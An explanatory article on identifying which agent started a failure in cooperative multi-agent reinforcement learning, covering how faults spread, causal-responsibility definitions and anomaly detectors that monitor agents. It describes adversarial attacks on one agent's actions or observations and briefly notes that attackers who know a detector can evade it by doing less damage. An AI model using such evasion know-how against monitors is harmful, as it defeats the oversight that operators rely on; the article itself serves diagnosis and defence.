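# Finding the agent that started a failure in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

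## Learned teams and how a failure spreads through them

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to maximise a reward they share. An agent is anything that makes its own decisions within the team, such as a robot, a vehicle, a set of traffic lights or a unit in a video game. Researchers have applied MARL to traffic control, autonomous driving, cellular base stations and voltage control in power grids.

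Agents that learn together come to depend on each other, which makes the team fragile. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tampered with the inputs of one agent in a team that fought simulated battles. Their changes summed to 8.3 on average across 96 input numbers, each ranging from −1 to 1. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, even though they did not tamper with the other agents.

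Repairing such a team requires knowing where the failure began. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, and use the epidemiological term "Patient-0" for the agent they are looking for. A plainer term is "source agent", meaning the agent whose fault started the failure. An affected agent is a healthy teammate that fails, or only looks abnormal, because of that fault.

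### A team as a decision process

The usual mathematical model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives the full definition. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state $s$, which the agents generally cannot observe in full. Each agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, all of them at once, and the combined choice $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the joint action. Three functions then determine what happens:

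- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $O(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the agents then receive the observations $\mathbf{o} = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$, one for each.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.

An agent's policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, is the learned rule it uses to choose an action $a_i$ based on $h_i$, its own history of observations and actions. The policy uses this history because a single observation is often not enough to act on. The agents are trained to find the set of policies that maximises the expected sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less.

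A small example is the task that Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, call cooperative navigation and most later papers call Simple Spread. Three agents move about a flat plane that holds three landmarks, and the team should end up with an agent on every landmark. According to the documentation of the current version, Farama's *Simple Spread*, each agent can stand still or move in one of four directions, and an episode lasts 25 steps. Its observation is a list of 18 numbers, which include its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and of the other two agents. The team's reward is higher the closer the nearest agent is to each landmark:

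$$R = -\sum_{\text{landmarks } \ell} \; \min_i \, \lVert x_i - \ell \rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the position of agent $i$. Nothing in the task assigns a landmark to an agent. Each one has to work out which landmark is its own from where the others are, and this is the dependence through which a fault will later travel.

### Training together, acting alone

Most cooperative teams learn under a scheme called centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state or every agent's actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Much of the extra information goes into a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the state and, in some methods, from all the agents' actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains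 that the deployed team doesn't use the critic, because agents need only their policies to act.

MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced, is one of two algorithms that come up repeatedly in work on source agents. It trains one critic per agent, $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which takes as input all the agents' actions and state information $\mathbf{x}$, such as all their observations. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's observation, and training shifts the policy towards actions that its critic rates more highly.

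*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces HATRPO, whose critic estimates the value of the state, $V(s)$, and does not take actions as input. HATRPO updates the agents one after another in random order and limits how far each policy can move in a single update.

A MADDPG critic is much more useful for diagnosis than $V(s)$ because it takes the agents' actions as inputs. One can use it to compute, for example, how agent 1's expected reward would change if agent 3 had acted slightly differently. HATRPO's critic is $V(s)$, so Shefin and colleagues fit an additional critic, with actions as inputs, to recordings of the trained team and use it only for analysis.

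### Three test worlds

Simple Spread is the simplest environment in which researchers have tried to find faulty agents. Shefin and colleagues run it with three agents and with five. By default, every agent observes the positions of all the others, so it can always see a teammate's strange movement.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a good deal harsher. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, built it from battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. One agent controls each unit of the learned side, and the game's own scripted program controls the enemy. An agent observes only what lies within a radius of nine: the distance, health, shield and type of nearby units, and the last action of nearby allies. It can shoot at a radius of six. The default reward depends on the damage the team deals and the enemies it kills, with a bonus for winning.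 Good play depends on focus fire, in which several units attack one enemy until it dies and then turn to the next, ideally without wasting shots on an enemy that is already as good as dead. An agent that picks the wrong target spoils this for everyone. Shefin and colleagues use a battle of three units against three Zealots. (They describe their three as Marines, but in the benchmark's naming the "s" of the map 3s_vs_3z stands for Stalkers.)

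The third environment is a grid of city streets with an agent at every junction. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) simulates grids of 25 and 100 junctions, where each agent chooses the next phase of its traffic lights. The agents also communicate, and the policy learns to select which neighbours' information to use based on the traffic. A fault can therefore reach the next junction through the cars or the messages.

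### Kinds of fault

The most direct fault is a wrong action, where the agent carries out a different action from the one its policy picked. Experimenters often force the worst action they can find. Lin and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, which is to force the action that the agent's own network rates lowest. They found that this does limited harm, because an action that looks bad now may not matter much ten steps later. A separate policy that they trained to lower the team's long-run reward did more damage.

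An agent can also act sensibly on corrupted observations. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) gives an example with connected and autonomous vehicles merging onto a highway. In one episode, the injected fault makes vehicle 4 register vehicle 2 as further forward and faster than it is. Vehicle 4's policy is intact, but its action is wrong for the actual traffic. Murimi's traffic experiments include two faults of this type, random sensor noise and an inversion of the reported queues.

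When agents communicate, a bad message may have the same effect as a bad sensor, except that the corrupted input is in a teammate. Breakdown is a simpler failure, such as a traffic light sticking on one phase or a robot stopping. An outside attack can take any of these forms, and it may be impossible to tell from the recorded behaviour alone whether an attacker is holding a light on one phase or a relay has jammed. Finding the source agent does not require knowing which happened, but fixing it afterwards probably does.

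How far a test result generalizes depends on the kind of fault tested. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments with 13 disturbances: six to observations, six to actions and one to the environment. Teams that withstood noise in all the agents' actions could still fail when noise entered just one agent's observations. The study measured how well teams cope with disturbances, not how well a method finds the agent that started a failure, but the same limit plausibly applies to diagnosis. A diagnostic method that works when agents are forced to take wrong actions may not work when their sensors are broken.

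### How one wrong action becomes a team failure

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) points out that teammates can perceive an agent's misbehaviour only through its actions, whatever went wrong inside it. This holds for teams without messages. How the failure then spreads is easiest to follow in Simple Spread. Suppose landmarks A, B and C lie in a row, one unit apart. Agent 1 is on A, agent 2 is on B, and agent 3 is on its way to C.

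1. At step $t$, agent 3's policy selects a move towards C. A fault replaces it with a move towards B. Agents 1 and 2 act normally.
2. The joint action is now different, so the world moves to a different state. Agent 3 is closer to B than it would have been.
3. At step $t+1$, agent 2 receives an observation in which the numbers for agent 3's relative position have changed. Its sensors are working perfectly, and the numbers are true.
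4. Agent 2's policy is the same function as before, but it has a new input. If training taught it to give way when a teammate closes in on its landmark, it now selects a move off B and towards C.
5. At step $t+2$, the observations of agents 1 and 3 reflect agent 2's move as well as agent 3's. Their next actions may change in turn.

Only agent 3 is at fault. Agent 2 has followed its policy exactly, but a comparison with a normal episode will show it leaving a landmark it should have held.

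How strongly the next agent reacts depends on its policy in step 4. With only five possible actions, a small shift in the observation often leaves the chosen action unchanged, but past some point it switches the choice to a different action. A slight drift in agent 3's behavior can therefore cause an abrupt change in agent 2's, and a monitor may flag agent 2 first.

How a failure spreads depends on the environment. In SMAC, an agent's observation includes the last actions of nearby allies, so teammates can see a wrong action before it has much effect on the battlefield. Teammates beyond the sight radius get no direct sign of it. Samvelyan and colleagues note that they also cannot tell a distant ally from a dead one, so a unit that wanders out of sight may appear to have died. Because many policies use the whole history $h_i$, a strange observation can keep influencing an agent's choices after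 the fault has stopped.

Much of the damage can come through this indirect path. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), a study of causality in multi-agent decision processes, measures how much of an action's effect on the outcome passes through other agents' behaviour. In its experiments this share was often large, so an investigator who looks only at what the source agent did directly to the task could easily miss most of the harm.

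### The limits of a shared reward

A fall in the shared reward shows that the team is doing worse, but not which agent started the decline. For example, suppose the episode above ends with agent 1 on landmark A, agent 3 on B, and agent 2 halfway to C. The final reward is −0.5 because A and B are covered and C is half a unit from the nearest agent.

Now suppose agent 2 is faulty instead. It leaves B for no reason and stalls halfway to C. Agent 3's policy treats C as taken and B as free, so agent 3 turns round and covers B. The agents finish in the same places as before and the final reward is again −0.5, although a different agent caused the failure. The rewards along the way might differ between the two episodes, but each is still a single number shared by all three agents and computed from their positions.

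The same ambiguity already causes trouble in training. Lowe and colleagues describe a task in which a speaker names a landmark and a listener has to go there. If the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalized too, even when it named the right landmark. They also prove that in a simple game that gives a reward only when all $N$ agents choose the matching action, the chance that a single trial moves learning in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$. A critic that sees every agent's actions eases the problem. With MADDPG, which uses such a critic, the listener reached the right landmark 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends.

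Even a separate reward for each agent may not show which one started a failure. Simple Spread's default settings mix the team reward with individual penalties for collisions, but both agents lose a point when they collide, regardless of which one swerved. Murimi observes that in traffic, a low reward at one junction may come from congestion that started somewhere else.

Murimi also tested the idea by ranking junctions by reward and treating the lowest as the most suspect. The test measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty agent ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.500, no better than chance, for all four kinds of fault on both grids. Getting exactly 0.500 every time suggests that the junctions were tied, as they would be if they all received the same reward.

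## What makes an agent the source of a failure

There are at least three ways to decide which agent is the source of a failure, and they can name different agents in the same episode:

- the first agent to deviate from normal behaviour
- the agent that received the fault
- the agent whose correction would have prevented the failure

Shefin and colleagues use two definitions of the source in the same paper. They define Patient-0 as the first agent to enter a non-robust state, where a small change in the agent's observation could cause a large change in its policy's output. When they score their method, however, they count the agent they attacked as the correct answer. In one episode of Simple Spread with five agents, they attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7, and agent 3's own score stayed fairly low during the attack. Agent 1 therefore seems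 to fit their definition of Patient-0, but they call it a false Patient-0 and agent 3 the true one.

The two criteria can disagree because the attack replaces an agent's action, while the detector measures how sensitive an agent's policy is to its observations. The attacked agent's policy can be stable even when the attacker overrides its output. At the same time, a teammate's policy may be sensitive because the teammate is observing something it rarely encountered in training.

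Scoring the first alarm against the attacked agent is probably the right choice. Scoring it against the agent that became non-robust first would come close to checking the detector against itself, because only the detector, with its chosen threshold, can measure which agent that was. But the attacked agent is known only in experiments, since nobody has a record of where a fault entered a deployed team. The attacked agent may also not be the source of the failure. For example, a fault might force a bad move at step 5, which the teammates make up for, before the team fails at step 20 for an unrelated reason.

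The first criterion is more useful if "deviate" means that an agent's action differs from what its own policy would do given what it observed, rather than from what the agent does in a normal episode. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) applies this idea to networks of measured variables. If a variable's value is strange but likely given its inputs, the inputs caused it, not the variable itself. In the earlier Simple Spread example, agent 2's move off landmark B is strange for a normal episode but expected once agent 3 approaches, so agent 2 has not deviated in this stricter sense.

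This approach assumes, as *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) does, that a small number of broken mechanisms cause an anomaly and the rest work as expected. Without such an assumption, every node could count as a root cause, as *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) points out. In a team of agents, each agent's mechanism has to include its sensors as well as its policy, because checking the policy alone would miss an agent with corrupted observations.

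### The decisive step

The third criterion depends on what would have happened after a correction. Its clearest definitions come from research on teams of language models, where investigators also want to know which agent ruined a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a "decisive error" as a mistake whose correction turns a failed run into a successful one. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, give a cleaner version. Let $\tau$ be the recorded failure, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, and $a_t^\star$ the ideal action at that step. The corrected run $\mathcal{R}(\tau, t)$ keeps everything before step $t$, replaces $a_t$ with $a_t^\star$, and lets the agents continue from there under the same policies. Then

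$$\mathcal{K}(\tau) = \{\, t : \tau \text{ fails and } \mathcal{R}(\tau, t) \text{ succeeds} \,\}, \qquad t^\star(\tau) = \min \mathcal{K}(\tau).$$

The decisive step $t^\star$ is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into success. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

In these language-model teams, only one agent acts at each step, so the step identifies the agent. MARL agents all act at every step, so $\mathcal{K}$ must contain pairs $(i, t)$ of an agent and a step. Two agents can then tie for the earliest step, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

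The two versions differ in what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", while Xia and colleagues leave the policies unchanged. Suppose agent 1 makes a fatal error at step 3 and agent 2 makes an unrelated fatal error at step 9. If the policies stay the same, correcting either error leaves the other in place, so $\mathcal{K}$ is empty. If the correction at step 3 also fixes all later actions, step 3 becomes decisive and agent 2's error goes undetected. For a team of trained agents, leaving the policies unchanged seems better, because each rerun then tests one change.

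Choosing the earliest step is a convention. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the root cause as unique and state that other steps may still contain errors. Others choose a step by the role it played. When several repairs would work, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favors the step that introduced the error over steps that carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) excludes errors that the team repaired before the end, and treats the agent that made an error as the source even if a later agent failed to catch it. Applied to MARL, this last rule means that a healthy teammate that could have compensated for a fault but didn't is not the source.

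### A crash with three vehicles

Suppose vehicles A, B and C are driving in adjacent lanes, from left to right.

1. At step 1, C speeds up a little, as it often does in light traffic.
2. At step 5, A's policy selects staying in its lane, but a fault steers it into B's lane.
3. At step 6, B observes A closing in and swerves right, as it learned to do in training.
4. At step 7, B hits C.

Correcting A prevents the crash, and so does making B brake instead of swerve. Making C hold its speed at step 1 might also prevent it, because C would then be further back and B would swerve into an empty lane. If the replacement can be any action, $\mathcal{K}$ contains all three, and its earliest member is C's harmless acceleration. Searching far enough back will often turn up a harmless action like this, because a small early change affects where every agent is later.

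Requiring an "ideal" action doesn't rule out C as the source, because with hindsight C's ideal action was to hold its speed. Jin and colleagues require the corrective action to be feasible, and *DeFA* (2026) likewise considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. Feasibility doesn't rule out C either, because C could easily have held its speed.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives a real example of the same difficulty. A man braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit him from behind. The lorry was so heavy that its driver could not have stopped in time. The man could presumably have avoided the collision by driving on, but he was trying to obey the law, and few people would call his braking the fault.

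The replacement therefore has to be what a healthy copy of the agent would have done in the same situation:

$$\tilde{a}_{i,t} = \pi_i(\hat{h}_{i,t}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the trained policy, written here as if it always picks the same action for the same history, and $\hat{h}_{i,t}$ is the history the agent would have had with working sensors and correct messages. C already took its healthy action at step 1, so the replacement changes nothing and the rerun ends in the same crash. The same is true of B's swerve. Only A's action changes, and $\mathcal{K}$ contains only A at step 5.

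Research on responsibility in traffic uses a similar baseline. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one agent's action narrows another's options. They compare the action with a "move de rigueur", the move that norms would lead one to expect. Let $V_j$ be the volume of agent $j$'s actions that avoid a collision. Agent $i$'s responsibility for what happens to $j$ is

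$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{V_j(i \text{ makes the expected move}) - V_j(\text{actual})}{V_j(i \text{ makes the expected move}) + \epsilon},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. An agent that makes the expected move scores exactly zero towards everyone else. The result depends heavily on what one expects. The simplest choice George and colleagues mention is to keep the same speed and direction, and under it B's swerve counts against B. A model in which vehicles move away from others that come too close could clear it. A trained policy is a convenient baseline because it already exists and nobody has to write down the norms.

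One drawback of using the trained policy as the standard is that B can never be the source, even though it learned to swerve without checking the next lane. An engineer may well want to retrain B, but whether to retrain it is a separate question from which agent started this crash.

With a random policy, a healthy agent may choose differently each time it faces the same history. If C sometimes holds its speed, a rerun that draws C's action afresh may avoid the crash by luck, and C will again look like a possible source of the failure. One remedy is to reuse the random draws from the recorded episode, which requires a model that separates the draws from the decisions.

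### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build such a model for the Dec-POMDP. They rewrite every random part of the process as a fixed function plus a noise variable. An agent's action, for example, becomes

$$A_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t}, U_{i,t}),$$

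where $I_{i,t}$ is the agent's information state, meaning whatever it uses to decide, and $U_{i,t}$ is the noise. Once all the noise values are fixed, only one episode is possible. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one changes an action, keeps the noise and computes the episode again. Several such models can fit the same process equally well and still disagree about what would have happened, so the choice of model can affect which actions count as causes.

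The simplest definition of a cause is the but-for test from law. A set of actions caused an outcome if changing them would have prevented it and changing any smaller set would not. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how this test fails when agents react to events. For example, an assassin poisons a glass of water, but would have poisoned it one step later if it had not been poisoned already. Saving the victim requires changing the assassin's actions at both steps, so the test absurdly counts the decision not to poison the water the second time as part of the cause.

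A well-known definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handles this example by allowing some actions to be held fixed as they actually happened while others change. But it fails on another example, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water and the assassin, seeing this, poisons the wine instead. If the assassin's choice of wine is held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of death. But the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water, and the bodyguard could not have saved the victim by choosing differently.

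The new definition divides the actions in a but-for cause into two groups. An action belongs to the actual cause if its agent would have been in the same information state in the corrected episode. Otherwise, the action is only a contingency, a condition that has to hold for the correction to work. In the first example, the first poisoning is the cause and the second decision is a contingency. In the second example, only the assassin's action is a cause.

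This definition comes close to the idea that B's swerve was a response to A, but it doesn't identify the source on its own. It treats A's lane change, B's swerve and C's acceleration as three separate causes of the crash. Changing any one of these actions prevents the crash without changing anything before it, so each agent's information state stays the same. The definition allows any available alternative action. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that one can add a notion of normality to the definition, and restricting the alternatives to healthy actions would be one way to do so.

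They use the causes to calculate how responsible each agent is, starting from a definition in *Responsibility and blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004). Adapted to agents, the definition gives agent $i$ the largest value of $m/k$ over all the causes, where $m$ is the number of $i$'s actions in the cause and $k$ is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The assassin who would have tried again gets 1/2, because saving the victim requires two changes. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1, so the definition assigns less responsibility to the agent with the worse policy.

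Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this effect by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of $k$, and they take a weighted average over all the causes instead of the maximum:

$$\text{degree}_i = \frac{\sum_c b_c \, m_c / k_c}{\sum_c b_c}.$$

Here $c$ runs over the causes, each paired with one way of changing the outcome, and $b_c$ is the weight of $c$. Both assassins now get a degree of 1. Degrees range from 0 to 1 and need not add up to 1 across the team.

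A simulation of the card game TeamGoofspiel tested how much the choice of definition matters. Two teams of two players bid cards for prizes, and each definition was used to identify the actions that kept one team from winning. The simulation used hands of four to eight cards, with 50 failed games for each size. With six cards, the team takes 12 actions in a game. In most of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition treated at least two of the 12 as part of a cause when they should have been contingencies, and the but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on how the degrees were calculated.

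Even the corrected definition allowed 19 different combinations of cause, replacement and contingency in one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw. The greater share of responsibility moved from one player to the other as the weights took more of this information into account. Neither player is faulty, since both follow fixed rules. The experiment therefore shows how much the definitions disagree, but it can't show which of them would find a source agent.

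Searching for causes also takes a lot of computation. In Simple Spread with three agents, five possible actions and 25 steps, there are 300 ways to change one action and about 311 million ways to change four. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of choices and spends more time on branches that look promising. At each point, the search chooses a step, an agent and a replacement action, then either tests the changes so far or adds another. When a set of changes reverses the outcome, the search drops every larger set that contains it, because a cause has to be minimal. Each agent's degree of responsibility guides the search in turn. A further score can reward changes that bring the losing team closer to winning.

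For a single game of ten-card Euchre, an exhaustive search can take more than 10 billion simulated steps, while the tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000. For ten-card Spades, the figures were 6.2 billion and 350,000. Both searches tried at most four changes at a time.

These results assume that the noise is known. When it isn't, the method samples possible noise values that fit the recording and averages the answers. With 10 samples, the estimates were within 0.25 of the true degree for every agent in more than 75% of runs in each game, which is a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation may not help if the recording contains too little information about the noise. Saving a simulator's random seed avoids the problem, but this isn't possible for recordings of real traffic, which have no seed.

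Restricting replacements to healthy actions makes the search much smaller. Each agent has one replacement per step instead of four, so Simple Spread has at most 75 single corrections. Most of them change nothing because the agent was already following its policy.

### Several sources, or none

Several agents often err in the same run, as Zhang and colleagues found when they labelled failed runs of language-model teams. In such runs, a method that always names one agent will leave out the other agents' errors. Three variations on the crash show what can happen.

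In the first case, separate faults steer both A and C into B's lane at the same step, and either vehicle alone would have hit B. In the second case, B has learned to brake when the lane beside it is occupied. One fault steers A into B's lane and another hides C from B's side sensor, so B swerves instead of braking. Neither fault would have caused a crash without the other. In the third case, there are no faults and every vehicle does what it learned to do, but together they leave B nowhere to go.

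| What went wrong | Rerun with one fault corrected | Rerun with all faults corrected | What a method should output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two faults, each sufficient | Crash | No crash | Both agents, to be repaired together |
| Two faults, jointly necessary | No crash, whichever fault is corrected | No crash | Both agents, as alternative repairs |
| Healthy actions that add up to harm | Nothing to correct | Crash | No source agent; the team's joint policy is at fault |

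The first two rows are easy to mix up. If either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, preventing it requires repairing both, but if the failure requires both faults, repairing one is enough. Ranking agents by suspicion doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both agents rank near the top in each.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines an output that can distinguish the two variations. Its "minimal repair family" lists every set of corrections that restores success and contains no smaller set that would also do so. For the first variation the family is $\{\{A, C\}\}$, meaning that A and C must both be corrected. For the second it is $\{\{A\}, \{B\}\}$, meaning that correcting either A or B is enough. The method tries single corrections first, then pairs that don't include a correction that already worked. On 90 simulated workflows that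 fit its assumptions, it found the complete family every time, using an average of 25.3 reruns, versus 56.3 for an exhaustive search. Trying only one correction at a time found none of the families that required two corrections together.

One of those assumptions would hold less well in cooperative MARL. The method considers a pair of events only if neither could have influenced the other. In Simple Spread every agent observes every other, so nearly every action can influence all the later ones, and few pairs would qualify apart from actions taken at the same step. A version for MARL would have to drop this filter and do the extra reruns.

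When each fault is enough to cause the failure on its own, several of the measures described above give odd results. The set $\mathcal{K}$ is empty, which suggests that no agent is to blame. George and colleagues' measure can also fail, because if A and C each leave B without a safe action, $V_B$ is zero even if one of them makes the expected move, and both score zero. Chockler and Halpern's measure handles such cases better. In their example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. If either rock is enough to break it, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and if it takes both rocks, each has a degree of 1. The first figure is lower because more has to change before the bottle survives, not because the faults are less serious.

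When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (2026) still names one agent by selecting the correction that reduces the failure most. This could work in Simple Spread, where the reward measures how far the team was from its goal. It does not work for a crash, which either happens or doesn't. In both settings, it leaves a faulty agent in the team.

In another version of the rock story, which Triantafyllou and Radanovic use to introduce the problem, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Correcting Suzy's throw doesn't save the bottle, although her rock broke it. An investigator can often identify the actual cause by describing the outcome more precisely, because "B was in a crash" may have two sufficient causes while "A hit B at step 6" has one. The method should still report the other fault, since that fault would have caused a crash by itself.

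When both faults are necessary, $\mathcal{K}$ has two members and the earliest-step rule selects whichever agent erred first. Fixing only that agent would prevent this crash from recurring but leave B with a broken sensor. It would be better to report both faults, with a reason for each. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes this form of answer for failures with more than one plausible explanation.

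A failure is harder to trace when no agent is faulty. On a grid of traffic lights, for example, every junction may sensibly give a long green to its longest queue, and several of them may send their cars to the same junction at once. $\mathcal{K}$ is empty here, just as it is when two faults are each enough to cause the failure. Rerunning the episode with every agent healthy from the start can distinguish the two cases. If the team succeeds, faulty agents caused the failure and the search should continue with pairs and larger sets. If it still fails, no agent's fault was needed to produce the failure, and the cause may lie in the joint policy or outside the agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes a similar point about attacks, describing how hidden conditions in the environment can produce failures that look like an agent's misconduct.

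Philosophers and logicians call a harm for which nobody is responsible a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, describe two factories that each hold enough pollutant to kill the local fish. On their definition, an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Neither factory is responsible when the fish die, because the other might have released its pollutant anyway. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) shows that treating several parties as a single agency often closes the gap, though some groupings leave it open. For a jointly trained team, the obvious grouping is the whole team, since the same training process produced all its policies from the same reward. If the team fails although no agent is faulty, an engineer should examine that reward and the situations the team met in training.

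## Detecting when each agent departs from normal

A detector uses an agent's recorded behaviour to compute a deviation score, which measures how far the agent is from normal at each time step. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, and the first time step at which this happens is the agent's onset. "Normal" can mean what teammates have come to expect of the agent, how steady its policy is on familiar observations, what the other agents are doing, or what the policy itself prescribes. An investigator's options depend mostly on what the team recorded and whether the investigator can inspect the policy networks.

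| Detector | What it needs | What raises suspicion | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | Fault-free episodes; teammates' observations; the agent's actions | An action that teammates would not expect | A score at every step |
| Taylor remainder | Fault-free episodes; access to the policy network | A policy whose confidence bends sharply as its observation changes | A score at every step |
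| Comparison across agents | A recording of many similar agents | An agent unlike the rest | One score per recording |
| Likelihood ratio | The exact action probabilities of each policy | Actions that fit a suspected fault better than the policy | A score at every step |

### Predicting a teammate's actions

If agent 2 can usually guess what agent 3 will do next, a run of bad guesses suggests that something is wrong with agent 3. Kazari and colleagues built a detector on this idea in 2023 for teams that choose from a short list of actions. Each agent has one recurrent neural network (a network with a memory of earlier inputs) for every teammate. The network takes in the agent's own observations and outputs a probability for each action the teammate might take. It learns from episodes in which the whole team is healthy, and the experiments used 20,000 of these.

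An action's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its predicted probability to that of the most likely action. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to moving left and 0.05 to moving right. Moving left then scores 0, and moving right scores log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. Dividing by the highest probability takes the network's confidence into account. If the network gives each of five actions a probability of 0.2, all five score 0 because none is less likely than the others. The detector averages the scores over a window of recent steps and flags the teammate when the average falls below a fixed threshold.

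The tests covered two SMAC battles, a predator game called Tag and a food-gathering game, with one agent under attack. When the attacker controlled that agent's actions, the AUC was between 0.979 and 1. When it corrupted the agent's observations, the AUC ranged from 0.873 in the food-gathering game to 0.999 in SMAC. The AUC measures how well the detector separates attacked episodes from normal ones, so it doesn't show whether the detector also flagged healthy teammates. Kazari and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the agents' observations are only weakly related, and when a task needs such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's policy ruins the cooperation. Attackers who know how a detector works can often evade it, usually by doing less damage.

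Averaging also delays detection. If the window covers the whole episode and a fault begins at step 50, the first bad scores have to outweigh 49 normal ones. In a SMAC battle of up to 150 steps, the detector took an average of fewer than 10 steps to catch attacks that began at the start, and up to about 20 for attacks that began later.

Many robots and power controllers don't choose from a list. They set continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. One could divide each quantity into intervals, but nine quantities with three intervals each already make 19,683 combined actions. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, predict a Gaussian distribution instead. The observer's network outputs the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ of the teammate's next action, which takes only 54 numbers in the nine-dimensional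 case. The normality score compares the predicted density $f_t$ at the actual action $a_t$ with its highest value:

$$z_t = \log\frac{f_t(a_t)}{\max_x f_t(x)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t).$$

The score is zero when the teammate's action equals the predicted mean $\mu_t$, and it falls as the action moves away from that mean. If the predicted distribution is correct and the action has $d$ dimensions, $(a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t)$ is a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. This sum has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, so $z_t$ has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$.

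Neither figure depends on the situation, so the same standard applies at every step even though the expected action changes. Real predictions are only approximately Gaussian, but the averages for healthy agents were −2.010 and −4.441, close to the theoretical values of −2 and −4.5.

Detecting a fault now means noticing that the average of $z_t$ has shifted. The detector uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a standard tool for this problem. With $m=-d/2$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{d/2}$, it updates two running sums:

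$$c_t^- = \max\left\{0,\; c_{t-1}^- + \frac{m-z_t}{\sigma} - w\right\}, \qquad c_t^+ = \max\left\{0,\; c_{t-1}^+ + \frac{z_t-m}{\sigma} - w\right\}.$$

Subtracting the slack $w$ at every step tends to keep ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The sum $c_t^-$ grows when an agent's actions are too far from the prediction, and $c_t^+$ grows when they are unusually close to it, for instance because the actions vary less than they normally do. Either sum triggers an alarm when it passes its threshold.

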